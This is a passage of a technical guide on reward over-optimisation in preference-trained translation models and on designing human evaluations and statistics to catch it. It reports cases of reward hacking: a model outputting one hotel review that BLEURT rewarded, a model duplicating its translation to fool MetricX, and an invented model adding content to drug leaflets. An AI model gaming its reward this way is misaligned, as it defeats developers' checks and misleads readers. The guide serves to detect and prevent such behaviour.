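Larger reward models and more preference data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty worked like stopping early, since the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without it, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also moved much further from the starting model than best-of-*n* did for a similar gain, so a KL divergence that was safe with one method can't serve as a limit for another.

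Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the useful distance depends on the amount of preference data. They treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the average gain in true reward can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

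Here *p* is the share of all responses that would be relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, increasing *K* further can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. If *p* is 0.01, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the useful *K* from 5.3 to 7.6 and the largest possible gain by about a fifth. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Training much longer on the same preference data is therefore a reason to suspect over-optimisation.

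Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits the GPT-4-judged win rates of models trained with DPO and similar methods. A length correction in the training objective didn't fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

The gold score in these studies also comes from a model, so the studies show how one model's preferences diverge from another's. The human results on summaries suggest that a model's preferences diverge from people's in the same way, but they don't establish the exact curve.

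### Two outcomes of training on BLEURT

Two translation studies trained models to optimize BLEURT, a learned metric that compares the output with a reference, and reached very different results. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) covered translation from four languages into English.

| Source language | BLEU before | BLEU after | BLEURT before | BLEURT after |
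|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.202 |

The researchers read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen by at least 0.3 and a smoothed version of BLEU had fallen by at least 3%. They judged 25 better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. Most of the improvements were word choices closer in meaning to the reference.

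Crowd workers compared 50 pairs of translations in each language except Romanian. Across the three languages, the BLEURT-trained model covered more of the meaning in 23% of pairs and less in 17%, a difference that could easily be chance with so few pairs. The two models were even on fluency and nearly even on accuracy. For Japanese, where BLEU fell by 8 points, the BLEURT-trained model was more accurate in 26% of pairs and less in 29%. The workers mostly judged against the reference translation because few could read the source. These results rule out a collapse in quality, and the 40 translations the researchers read show that BLEU can fall when translations improve. Those 40 don't show that the models improved overall, because the researchers read only sentences on which BLEURT had risen sharply.

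Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe a training collapse in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. Their English–German model learned to translate unrelated sentences as the same ungrammatical hotel review. It gave this review for 689 of 3,003 test sentences and an almost identical one for another 386. BLEURT scored the review at 0.87 even when the reference was "123". The model's average BLEURT score rose by 15%, while BLEU fell to zero and COMET was far below zero.

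The direction of translation is the most likely reason for the difference. When Yan and colleagues instead trained models to translate into English from German, Chinese and Finnish, the other learned metrics rose along with BLEURT. Their German–English data came from the same WMT collection that Shu and colleagues used, and training was stable in both studies. The collapse must therefore depend on something about the German output or how BLEURT scores it. Hotel reviews were easy for the model to produce because they are common in the training data, but the data also contains them in English, so their frequency can't fully explain the collapse.

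The studies also used different versions of BLEURT and different loss functions, and neither tested these factors separately. But both kept the checkpoint with the highest BLEURT score. For German–English, Yan and colleagues reached that checkpoint after 100 training steps. For English–German, BLEURT kept rising for 5,750 steps as the translations got worse, so choosing the highest score meant keeping a ruined model.

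Early in the English–German run, BLEURT, COMET and another learned metric, UniTE, all rose while BLEU fell, which was much the same pattern as in the earlier study. COMET and UniTE also collapsed, but only later. When BLEU falls while learned metrics rise, the run may therefore be starting to collapse or may be succeeding, and evaluators may need later checkpoints to tell which.

Adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss to the objective prevented the collapse, and so did combining BLEURT with either COMET or BERTScore. The researchers confirmed that the repeated sentences had gone by measuring the entropy of the outputs. If *f_i* is the share of test sentences that receive output *i*, the entropy is

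$$H = -\sum_i f_i \log_2 f_i$$

When all 3,003 outputs are different, *H* is log₂ 3003, or 11.55. The references and both models trained on combined metrics had this value, while the model trained on BLEURT alone had 6.58. The test takes seconds to run and doesn't require references or another model.

### What quality estimation can miss

QE models have no reference that shows the correct language or content. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, found several ways in which translation models exploit this. In one example, the task was to translate into Chinese an English sentence saying that the head of the company Ring started it because the doorbell couldn't be heard from the workshop in the garage. MetricX, which scores errors from 0 (best) to 25, gave an English paraphrase a nearly perfect 0.66. A Japanese translation got 3.59. A Chinese version got 3.70 even though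 it included an invented claim that the company had used doorbells to attract customers.

A model with half a billion parameters learned to write its translation twice, and after training it did so in every output. The researchers think MetricX, which can also take a reference as input, treated the second copy as a reference. Larger models didn't learn to do this.

The researchers' remedy adds two checks to the reward. A language detector first identifies the language of the output, and the wrong language earns the minimum reward of −25. Otherwise the reward is

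$$r = -\text{MetricX error} + 20\,F, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A word aligner matches words in the source with words of similar meaning in the output. *P* is the number of matches divided by the length of the output, and *R* is the number of matches divided by the length of the source. If a ten-word source has a ten-word translation with nine matches, *F* is 0.9 and the translation scores 18 points. If the model pads the translation to 15 words without adding a match, *P* drops to 0.6 and *F* to 0.72, which lowers the score by 3.6 points. A translation that stops after six words, all matched, has an *F* of 0.75, so leaving things out also lowers the score.

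The researchers tested each part of the reward on LLaMAX3-8B, a multilingual translation model. The table's two scores are for translation out of a set of test languages. XCOMET used the reference translations here, and the researchers assigned its lowest score to outputs in the wrong language.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (old checkpoint) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
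| QE only | 92.4% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| QE and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| QE, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

With only the language check added, XCOMET rose by 5.1 points and spBLEU fell by 3.4. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to added content. The outputs were long compared with the references, which averaged 62 tokens, but the old checkpoint's outputs were even longer and had a higher spBLEU. Nobody rated this version by hand, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. Adding word alignment then raised spBLEU by 5.7 points and lowered XCOMET by only 0.6.

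Some of that gain may come from more literal translation, because a free paraphrase has fewer words that match the source one to one. The researchers also used spBLEU to choose the weight of 20. The human evaluation is therefore important. Native speakers compared the old checkpoint with the one trained on the full reward, without knowing which was which. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the new one in 42% of cases and rated the two equal in 34%, for a win rate of 59%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 39%, for a win rate of about 70%. The speakers confirmed the improvement, but they judged only two language directions, while the automatic scores covered 1,414.

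*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) describes a simpler safeguard: averaging CometKiwi with LaBSE, which measures how close in meaning two sentences in different languages are. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.53 across 5,060 translations, so a translation that exploits one will often fail to inflate the other.

### A gain on a QE reward that people confirmed

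Training on a QE model can also work without such additions. In *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2024) started with a model that translates English into 30 languages and trained it on five of them. The model generated 65 translations of each source sentence, and the researchers paired the one scored highest by CometKiwi with a randomly chosen one that scored clearly lower. They ran DPO on these pairs, sampled new translations from the updated model, and repeated the process for five rounds.

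CometKiwi scores rose, as expected. COMET-22 and BLEURT scores rose in all 30 languages, and average BLEU on one test set rose from 34.19 to 35.31. BLEU fell only for Hindi, by 0.4 points. Professional translators then marked errors in 100 segments for each of two languages that were not in the preference data. The average error penalty fell from 6.26 to 5.22 for Japanese and from 6.40 to 5.03 for Lithuanian, both statistically significant decreases.

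The researchers also measured drift by applying the method to a separate English–German model whose training data they had. The model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts text, rose from 7.2 to 9.4 on that data. A model can thus move away from human translations while its BLEU rises and its errors fall. But the human evaluation covered only languages that benefited indirectly, and left out the other five, including Hindi, that training acted on most directly.

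Fresh candidates in every round, five target languages, and DPO's built-in penalty for moving away from the old checkpoint may all have helped prevent reward hacking. The study compared DPO with fine-tuning on the chosen translations but didn't test whether these features prevent it.

### Checks on a training run

A developer should save checkpoints throughout training and score each one with the training reward, a lexical metric, and a reward model or judge not used in training. That held-out model should come from a different model family, because Yan and colleagues found that metrics built on the same pretrained model tended to rise and fall together. If the training reward keeps rising while the held-out model's score falls, over-optimisation is likely. If both rise, that is weaker evidence against over-optimisation, because they may share a fault.

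Human judges should then compare several checkpoints with the same opponent, as they did for the Reddit summaries. A final checkpoint may win 55% of comparisons with the old one while an intermediate checkpoint wins 62%. If that gap is larger than chance would explain, the run went on too long, even though the final checkpoint beat the old one. For best-of-*n* selection, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as *n* increases, so once quality has begun to fall, choosing among more candidates won't raise it again. Training runs have no such guarantee, so it is worth testing more checkpoints.

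Simple programs can test for the known tricks:

- the share of outputs in the wrong language or copied from the source;
- the ratio of output length to source length;
- the entropy of the outputs;
- the share of source words with a match in the output.

The evaluator should run the same tests on the old checkpoint, since LLaMAX3 already used the wrong language 7.7% of the time before training. The evaluator should also check the extremes of length and coverage, because padded and truncated outputs can cancel out in the average.

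The evaluator can also test the reward model on deliberately bad outputs, such as the source text, a correct translation into the wrong language, the same translation given twice, or a fluent sentence on another subject. If any of these scores about as well as a good translation, the evaluator knows to look for that fault in the new checkpoint's outputs.

No list of tricks is complete, so somebody still has to read the segments where the training reward rose most while the held-out score or the lexical score fell. They should also read a random sample, because the extreme cases show what went wrong or right but not how often it happened.

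### Why a lexical metric still helps

Lexical metrics are often poor at ranking good outputs. Stiennon and colleagues trained a summarization model on human preferences, then compared pairs of its summaries. ROUGE gave the higher score to the summary that people preferred 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The reward model did so 62% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

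Lexical metrics can still detect a collapse. Two good translations of a sentence may use different verbs and word order, but they usually share names, numbers and many common words. Small differences between their scores mostly reflect wording and say little about quality. A hotel review or a text in the wrong script shares almost nothing with the reference, so it scores far lower. Lexical metrics also have no learned preference for fluent or familiar text, so a model can't exploit them the way the English–German model exploited BLEURT.

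In the invented example at the start of this section, the lexical score drops from 46 to 40 while quality improves, and from 40 to 35 while quality declines, so neither drop alone is enough to tell whether quality rose or fell. The later drop to 5 can only mean that most of the outputs are no longer translations. Real runs show the same contrast. BLEU fell to zero in the English–German collapse, and spBLEU fell to 1.47 when QE was the only reward. For Japanese, BLEU fell 8 points to 20.75, and people found the translations about as good as before.

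An average can hide a failure that affects few outputs. If 2% of translations switch to the wrong language, BLEU drops from 30 to roughly 29.4, which looks like noise. Counting segments that score near zero is more sensitive, since 2% of a 2,000-segment test set is 40 segments. This count still misses a Portuguese translation where the task called for Spanish, because the two languages share so many words and letter sequences. A language detector is better for that. Lexical metrics also don't reliably catch a dropped "not" or an invented detail in an otherwise accurate summary.

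## Running the human evaluation and reaching a verdict

People who know both languages have to compare the outputs with the source to find the errors that automatic checks miss. Their time is expensive, so the evaluator should decide beforehand what they will record, how many segments they will read, and which results would justify releasing the new checkpoint.

### Marking errors

In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), an expert reads a translation beside its source, highlights each error, and labels its severity and category, such as mistranslation, omission or awkward style. A formula then turns these labels into a score. ESA (Error Span Annotation) is quicker. The annotator marks each error as minor or major, without a category, and then gives the whole translation a score from 0 to 100.

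WMT26 (2026) defines a minor error as one that doesn't affect the core message and a major error as one that confuses or misrepresents the meaning. It converts a list of errors into a score by subtracting 10 points from 100 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, stopping at zero. In the invented example below, the German source means "Take two tablets after eating. The medicine can make you tired."

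| Checkpoint | Translation | Errors | Score by formula | Annotator's ESA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | "Take after the food two tablets. The medicine can make tired." | Word order, "the food", missing "you" (all minor, style or grammar) | 92.5 | 70 |
| New | "Take two tablets before meals. This medicine may make you sleepy." | "before" instead of "after" (major, mistranslation) | 90 | 45 |

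A preference judgment would reduce all this to a single choice. A rater who read only the English would pick the new translation, but one who also checked the German would pick the old one. The marked errors explain both choices, because they show that the new checkpoint fixed three clumsy phrases but introduced a wrong instruction.

The new translation is also much further behind on one score than on the other. Under the formula, four clumsy phrases carry the same penalty as one wrong instruction, so an evaluator should report the number of major and minor errors in each category alongside any total.

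Kanojia and colleagues give an example from the human evaluation at WMT 2026. Corrected machine translations had fewer marked errors per segment than human translations made from scratch (0.81 against 1.22), but slightly more major errors (0.36 against 0.30). Annotators didn't read exactly the same segments of both, so differences between the texts may explain part of these results. None of the 561,481 marked errors in the released data has a category. To learn whether preference training has replaced clumsy wording with invented content, an evaluator needs MQM, or ESA with a category added to each error.

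### Experts and crowd workers

The choice of annotators can change the ranking. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), professional translators used MQM to evaluate ten of the best entries from WMT 2020, including human translations, in English–German and Chinese–English. Their ranking differed substantially from WMT's crowd-worker ranking and put human translations clearly ahead of machine translations. Some automatic metrics based on pretrained language models agreed with the experts better than the crowd workers did.

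A crowd's preference for the new checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that its translations are more accurate. Those systems date from 2020, and today's make fewer obvious mistakes, so expertise probably matters more now. But if the two checkpoints are equally accurate and the evaluator wants to know which style patients find easier to follow, they should ask patients rather than experts.

### Showing several translations at once

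ESA annotators used to see one translation at a time. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tests the version that WMT adopted in 2026, which shows several translations of the same document side by side, in random order. Annotators mark the errors in each translation and score it in steps of 5, using written descriptions of what the scores mean. For example, a score between 65 and 80 means the translation needs light proofreading. They can return to earlier screens and change their scores.

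Professional translators tried the method on 97 English–Japanese segments, with translations from nine systems and a person.

| Translations per screen | Seconds per translated segment | Average difference between two annotators' scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 |

Showing three translations per screen was fastest and gave the best agreement between annotators, though individual annotators were no more consistent with themselves than when they saw one at a time. A translation's score fell by about half a point on average when a stronger one appeared beside it. The human translation ranked fifth when annotators saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three. With so few segments, this change in rank could be chance, but an error is easier to notice when the translation beside it has the same phrase right.

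In a comparison of two checkpoints, the third column could hold a human translation or an intermediate checkpoint. Since the old and new outputs always appear together, any effect of one on the other is part of the comparison. The evaluator should shuffle the columns so that annotators can't learn which is which.

The organisers of WMT26 (2026) planned to use dynamic sampling so that people could judge nearly every system. The WMT 2026 findings paper, as listed by Machine Translate, calls the contest's evaluation "contrastive" and "dynamic". *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how dynamic sampling can work. Annotators first score every model on a few segments. The program then repeatedly picks a model to evaluate next, with a probability proportional to 1 divided by its current rank. With four checkpoints, the leader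 receives 48% of the further annotations and the others receive 24%, 16% and 12%.

The models then have scores on different segments, so a plain average would favour those scored on easier ones. The researchers therefore treat each score as the sum of the model's quality, the segment's difficulty and noise. They estimate the first two and use them to fill in the missing scores. This suits a developer who has saved many checkpoints and wants the best one. With only two checkpoints, it is simpler to have annotators score both on every segment.

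The 2026 evaluation produced 102,060 scored items for 48 systems, but some results still depended on how the scores were averaged. Annotators saw each spoken document as a single item, whereas a software document could contain up to 37 items. In the part of the data that Kanojia and colleagues analysed, spoken texts made up 20% of segments but 66% of documents. Averaging over segments ranked their machine-made references 13th of 44 systems, while averaging within documents first ranked them 20th. An evaluator should choose between these methods before seeing any scores.

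### When annotators disagree

Even professionals differ widely in how they score the same translation. Among the ten annotators in *Hy-MT3*, the standard deviation of the scores for a translation averaged 15.6 points. When a prompted judge scored each translation ten times, the standard deviation averaged only 3.3 points. But the judge agreed with the gold standard on the order of only 59.9% of translation pairs, better than seven of the annotators and worse than three. Consistency is a poor sign of accuracy, since a judge could be perfectly consistent by giving every translation 80 points.

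Disagreement matters more as systems approach human quality, because the differences between them are smaller. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-evaluated eight systems from a WMT contest. WMT's ESA annotations had divided them into only two statistically distinct groups, one of them containing seven systems. The researchers found six groups when they reran ESA and seven with their own protocol, RATE. So the first result largely reflected noise in the annotation and didn't show that the seven systems were equally good. But more groups don't guarantee a better ranking, because annotators who share a bias can also separate systems reliably.

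The same study found that some systems now surpass the human reference in accuracy, though the ranking of systems varied by protocol. But at WMT 2026, human translations made from scratch ranked first. Whichever result holds for a language pair, annotators who translate no better than the model may miss its subtler mistakes or mark a good solution as an error. A second expert should therefore check the major errors that would decide the verdict.

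For most of the other segments, one annotator each is enough. Suppose the real difference between the checkpoints varies from segment to segment with variance *s²*, and annotators add independent noise with variance *a²*. If *k* annotators score each segment and the budget allows *N* annotations in total, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{k s^2 + a^2}{N}$$

The standard error is smallest when *k* is 1. With *s* at 10 points, *a* at 15 and 600 annotations, it is 0.74 with one annotator per segment and 0.94 with three. Having more than one annotator score a small share of the segments is still useful for measuring agreement. The same person should score both checkpoints' translations of a segment, so that a strict annotator lowers both scores. The segments should be divided among several people, because if one person scored them all, that person's habits could affect every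 score and wouldn't average out.

### How many judgments are enough

If *n* independent judgments give a win rate of *p*, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A win rate of 54% on 400 judgments has an interval of about 49% to 59%, so it is compatible with no preference and with a clear one. To plan a study, the evaluator should instead ask how many judgments would detect a preference of a given size. For an 80% chance of telling a true win rate *p* from 50% at the usual 5% significance level, the number is

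$$n \approx \frac{\big(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

This gives about 195 judgments for a true win rate of 60%, 1,225 for 54% and 4,900 for 52%. Halving the win rate's margin over 50% roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed.

For the same reason, a study needs more judgments when annotators are careless. If they choose the wrong translation at random a quarter of the time, a true win rate of 58% looks like 54%, and the study needs about 1,225 judgments instead of 305. Ties carry less information than decisions, so a study also needs more segments if many ties are likely.

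The formulas assume that judgments are independent, but segments from one document share a topic and often a mistranslated term. If 400 segments come in documents of five, and the correlation between judgments in the same document is 0.2, the 400 judgments carry only as much information as 400/(1 + 4 × 0.2) ≈ 222 independent ones. Many short documents are therefore better than a few long ones, and confidence intervals should come from resampling whole documents.

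### Combining human and automatic scores

Automatic scores can reduce the number of annotations needed, even if they are biased. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapt a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to comparisons of two systems. Experts score both checkpoints on a random sample of *L* segments, and a metric scores them on those segments and on *U* others. Let *H* be the new checkpoint's average human score minus the old one's. Let *M_L* be the same difference in metric scores on the sample, and *M_U* the difference on the other segments. The estimated difference in human scores is

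$$\hat\delta = H + \lambda\,(M_U - M_L)$$

Suppose the experts score the new checkpoint 1 point higher, the metric scores it 3 points higher on the same segments and 4 points higher on the rest, and *λ* is 0.5. The estimate is then 1.5. It is higher than the experts' result because, judging by the metric, they happened to receive segments on which the new checkpoint did a little worse than usual.

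If the metric gives the new checkpoint two undeserved points on every segment, *M_U* and *M_L* both rise by two and the estimate stays the same. The metric can even be one that served as the training reward. What matters is how well it predicts on which segments the new checkpoint does better or worse. Let *ρ* be the correlation, across segments, between the human score differences and the metric's. With the best *λ*, the share of human annotations saved at the same precision is

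$$\frac{U}{L+U}\,\rho^2$$

When *U* is much larger than *L*, a correlation of 0.5 saves about 25% of the annotations and a correlation of 0.2 only 4%. A negative correlation of the same size saves just as many, because *λ* becomes negative too. Training against a metric may lower this correlation and so reduce the saving. Kanojia and colleagues found that CometKiwi's correlation with human scores on their text-only documents was 0.19. They correlated scores for one set of translations, not differences between two sets, but their result suggests that some QE metrics would save almost nothing.

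The method requires a random sample. If experts also read the segments where BLEU fell most, the evaluator should leave those segments out of the estimate. The usual confidence interval can also be unreliable in small samples, so Gao and colleagues provide a permutation test that relies on symmetry assumptions instead.

### Matching the results to an explanation

With the experts' results in hand, the evaluator can combine them with the earlier checks.

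| Results | Likely explanation | Usual decision |
|---|---|---|
| The fall in reference scores vanishes with new references, and experts find fewer errors | Real improvement | Ship |
| The win rate drops to about 50% under length control, and experts find as many errors as before | Judge bias | Disregard the win rate and keep the old checkpoint unless there is another reason to change |
| The training reward rises, and experts find more errors | Reward hacking | Return to an earlier checkpoint or retrain |
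| Wording and layout change, but the number and kind of errors don't | Harmless change of style | Let the intended readers choose, within the limits of the task brief |

A diagnosis of reward hacking needs one further test, because training can also cause errors unrelated to the reward, such as forgetting a rare language. The evaluator can correct the new errors by hand and score the corrected outputs with the reward model. If they get lower rewards than the originals, the reward favoured the errors. A falling score from a held-out reward model would support the same conclusion.

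The results may also differ between kinds of text, so the evaluator should divide the test set by language, subject or format before looking at the scores, and set a limit for each part: the largest loss in quality that would be acceptable for the product. The checkpoint passes if the whole confidence interval is better than the limit and fails if the whole interval is worse. If the interval includes the limit, the evaluator needs more data. A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't by itself show that the checkpoints are equally good, because a small study can miss a large loss.

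### An invented case

Heron is a hypothetical German–English model that translates health articles and drug leaflets. Its developers train it on preferences with CometKiwi as the reward. On a test set of 1,400 article segments and 600 leaflet segments, BLEU falls from 34.0 to 30.5, while a prompted judge from an unrelated model family picks the new checkpoint in 58% of pairs. Before looking further, the developers decide that the error penalty may rise by no more than 0.5 points per segment for either kind of text, with a major error counting as 10 points and a minor one as 2.5.

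They commission new references for 500 random segments, recompute the win rate on pairs of similar length, and compare the lengths of the outputs.

| Check | Articles | Leaflets |
|---|---|---|
| Change in BLEU, original references | −3.6 | −3.3 |
| Change in BLEU, new references | +0.2 | −3.0 |
| Win rate, all pairs | 57% | 60% |
| Win rate, pairs of similar length | 56% | 49% |
| Change in output length | +2% | +15% |

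For articles, the fall in BLEU came from the wording of the original references, and length doesn't explain the judge's preference. For leaflets, the fall in BLEU remains, but the judge's preference disappears in pairs of similar length. Only 150 leaflet pairs are of similar length, so the interval around 49% is wide, from 41% to 57%.

Experts then use MQM to mark errors in both checkpoints' translations of 400 random segments.

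| Errors | Articles, old | Articles, new | Leaflets, old | Leaflets, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments | 280 | 280 | 120 | 120 |
| Major: added content | 4 | 5 | 2 | 25 |
| Major: all other kinds | 52 | 29 | 16 | 14 |
| Minor | 196 | 120 | 60 | 48 |
| Penalty points per segment | 3.75 | 2.29 | 2.75 | 4.25 |

Over all 400 segments, the average penalty falls from 3.45 to 2.88. If the differences between the checkpoints have a standard deviation of 8 points per segment, the 95% interval for the change runs from −1.4 to 0.2. The upper end is below the limit of 0.5, so developers who looked only at the overall average would have released a model that adds its own advice to one leaflet segment in five.

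The articles pass, with a change of −1.5 and an interval from −2.4 to −0.5. The penalty for leaflets rises by 1.5, but its interval, from 0.1 to 2.9, includes the limit. The developers first try to narrow this interval with automatic scores. The prompted judge marks errors in all 600 leaflet segments, and the penalty based on its marks rises by 0.8 points on the 120 segments that the experts read and by 0.6 on the other 480. With a correlation of 0.5 and *λ* at 0.8, the estimate becomes 1.5 + 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.8), or 1.34, with an interval from 0.1 to 2.6. The judge's scores narrow the interval about as much as 30 more annotated segments would, which isn't enough to determine whether the leaflets pass.

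The experts read the remaining 480 leaflet segments. At the speed measured for contrastive ESA, 960 translations would take about 14 hours, and marking error categories adds to that time. The developers analyse this batch separately because they ordered it after seeing the first result. The penalty rises by 1.4 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.1, so the model fails on leaflets.

To find the cause, the developers delete the added content from the 25 leaflet translations in the first batch and rescore them with CometKiwi. The reward drops for 21 of them. In 30% of the test set, then, the model had learned to add content that raised its reward, and the judge's preference for longer answers hid the damage. In the other 70%, the references made a real improvement look like a loss.

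The developers can ship the new checkpoint for articles and keep the old one for leaflets. If the product can run only one model, they should keep the old one, because the new checkpoint broke a limit they had set in advance. Either way, they should retrain on pairs in which the rejected translation contains an addition and the chosen one is the same text without it.

*North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar targeted repair at Cohere. Reinforcement learning had barely changed the translation model's average score, from 80.1 to 80.0, but had made a few low-resource languages worse because the judge that supplied the reward was weak in them. A short round of DPO aimed at the remaining problems raised the average to 81.8. Those scores came from a prompted judge, so Heron's developers would still need experts to confirm their own repair, on leaflets not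 used in the first evaluation or the retraining.
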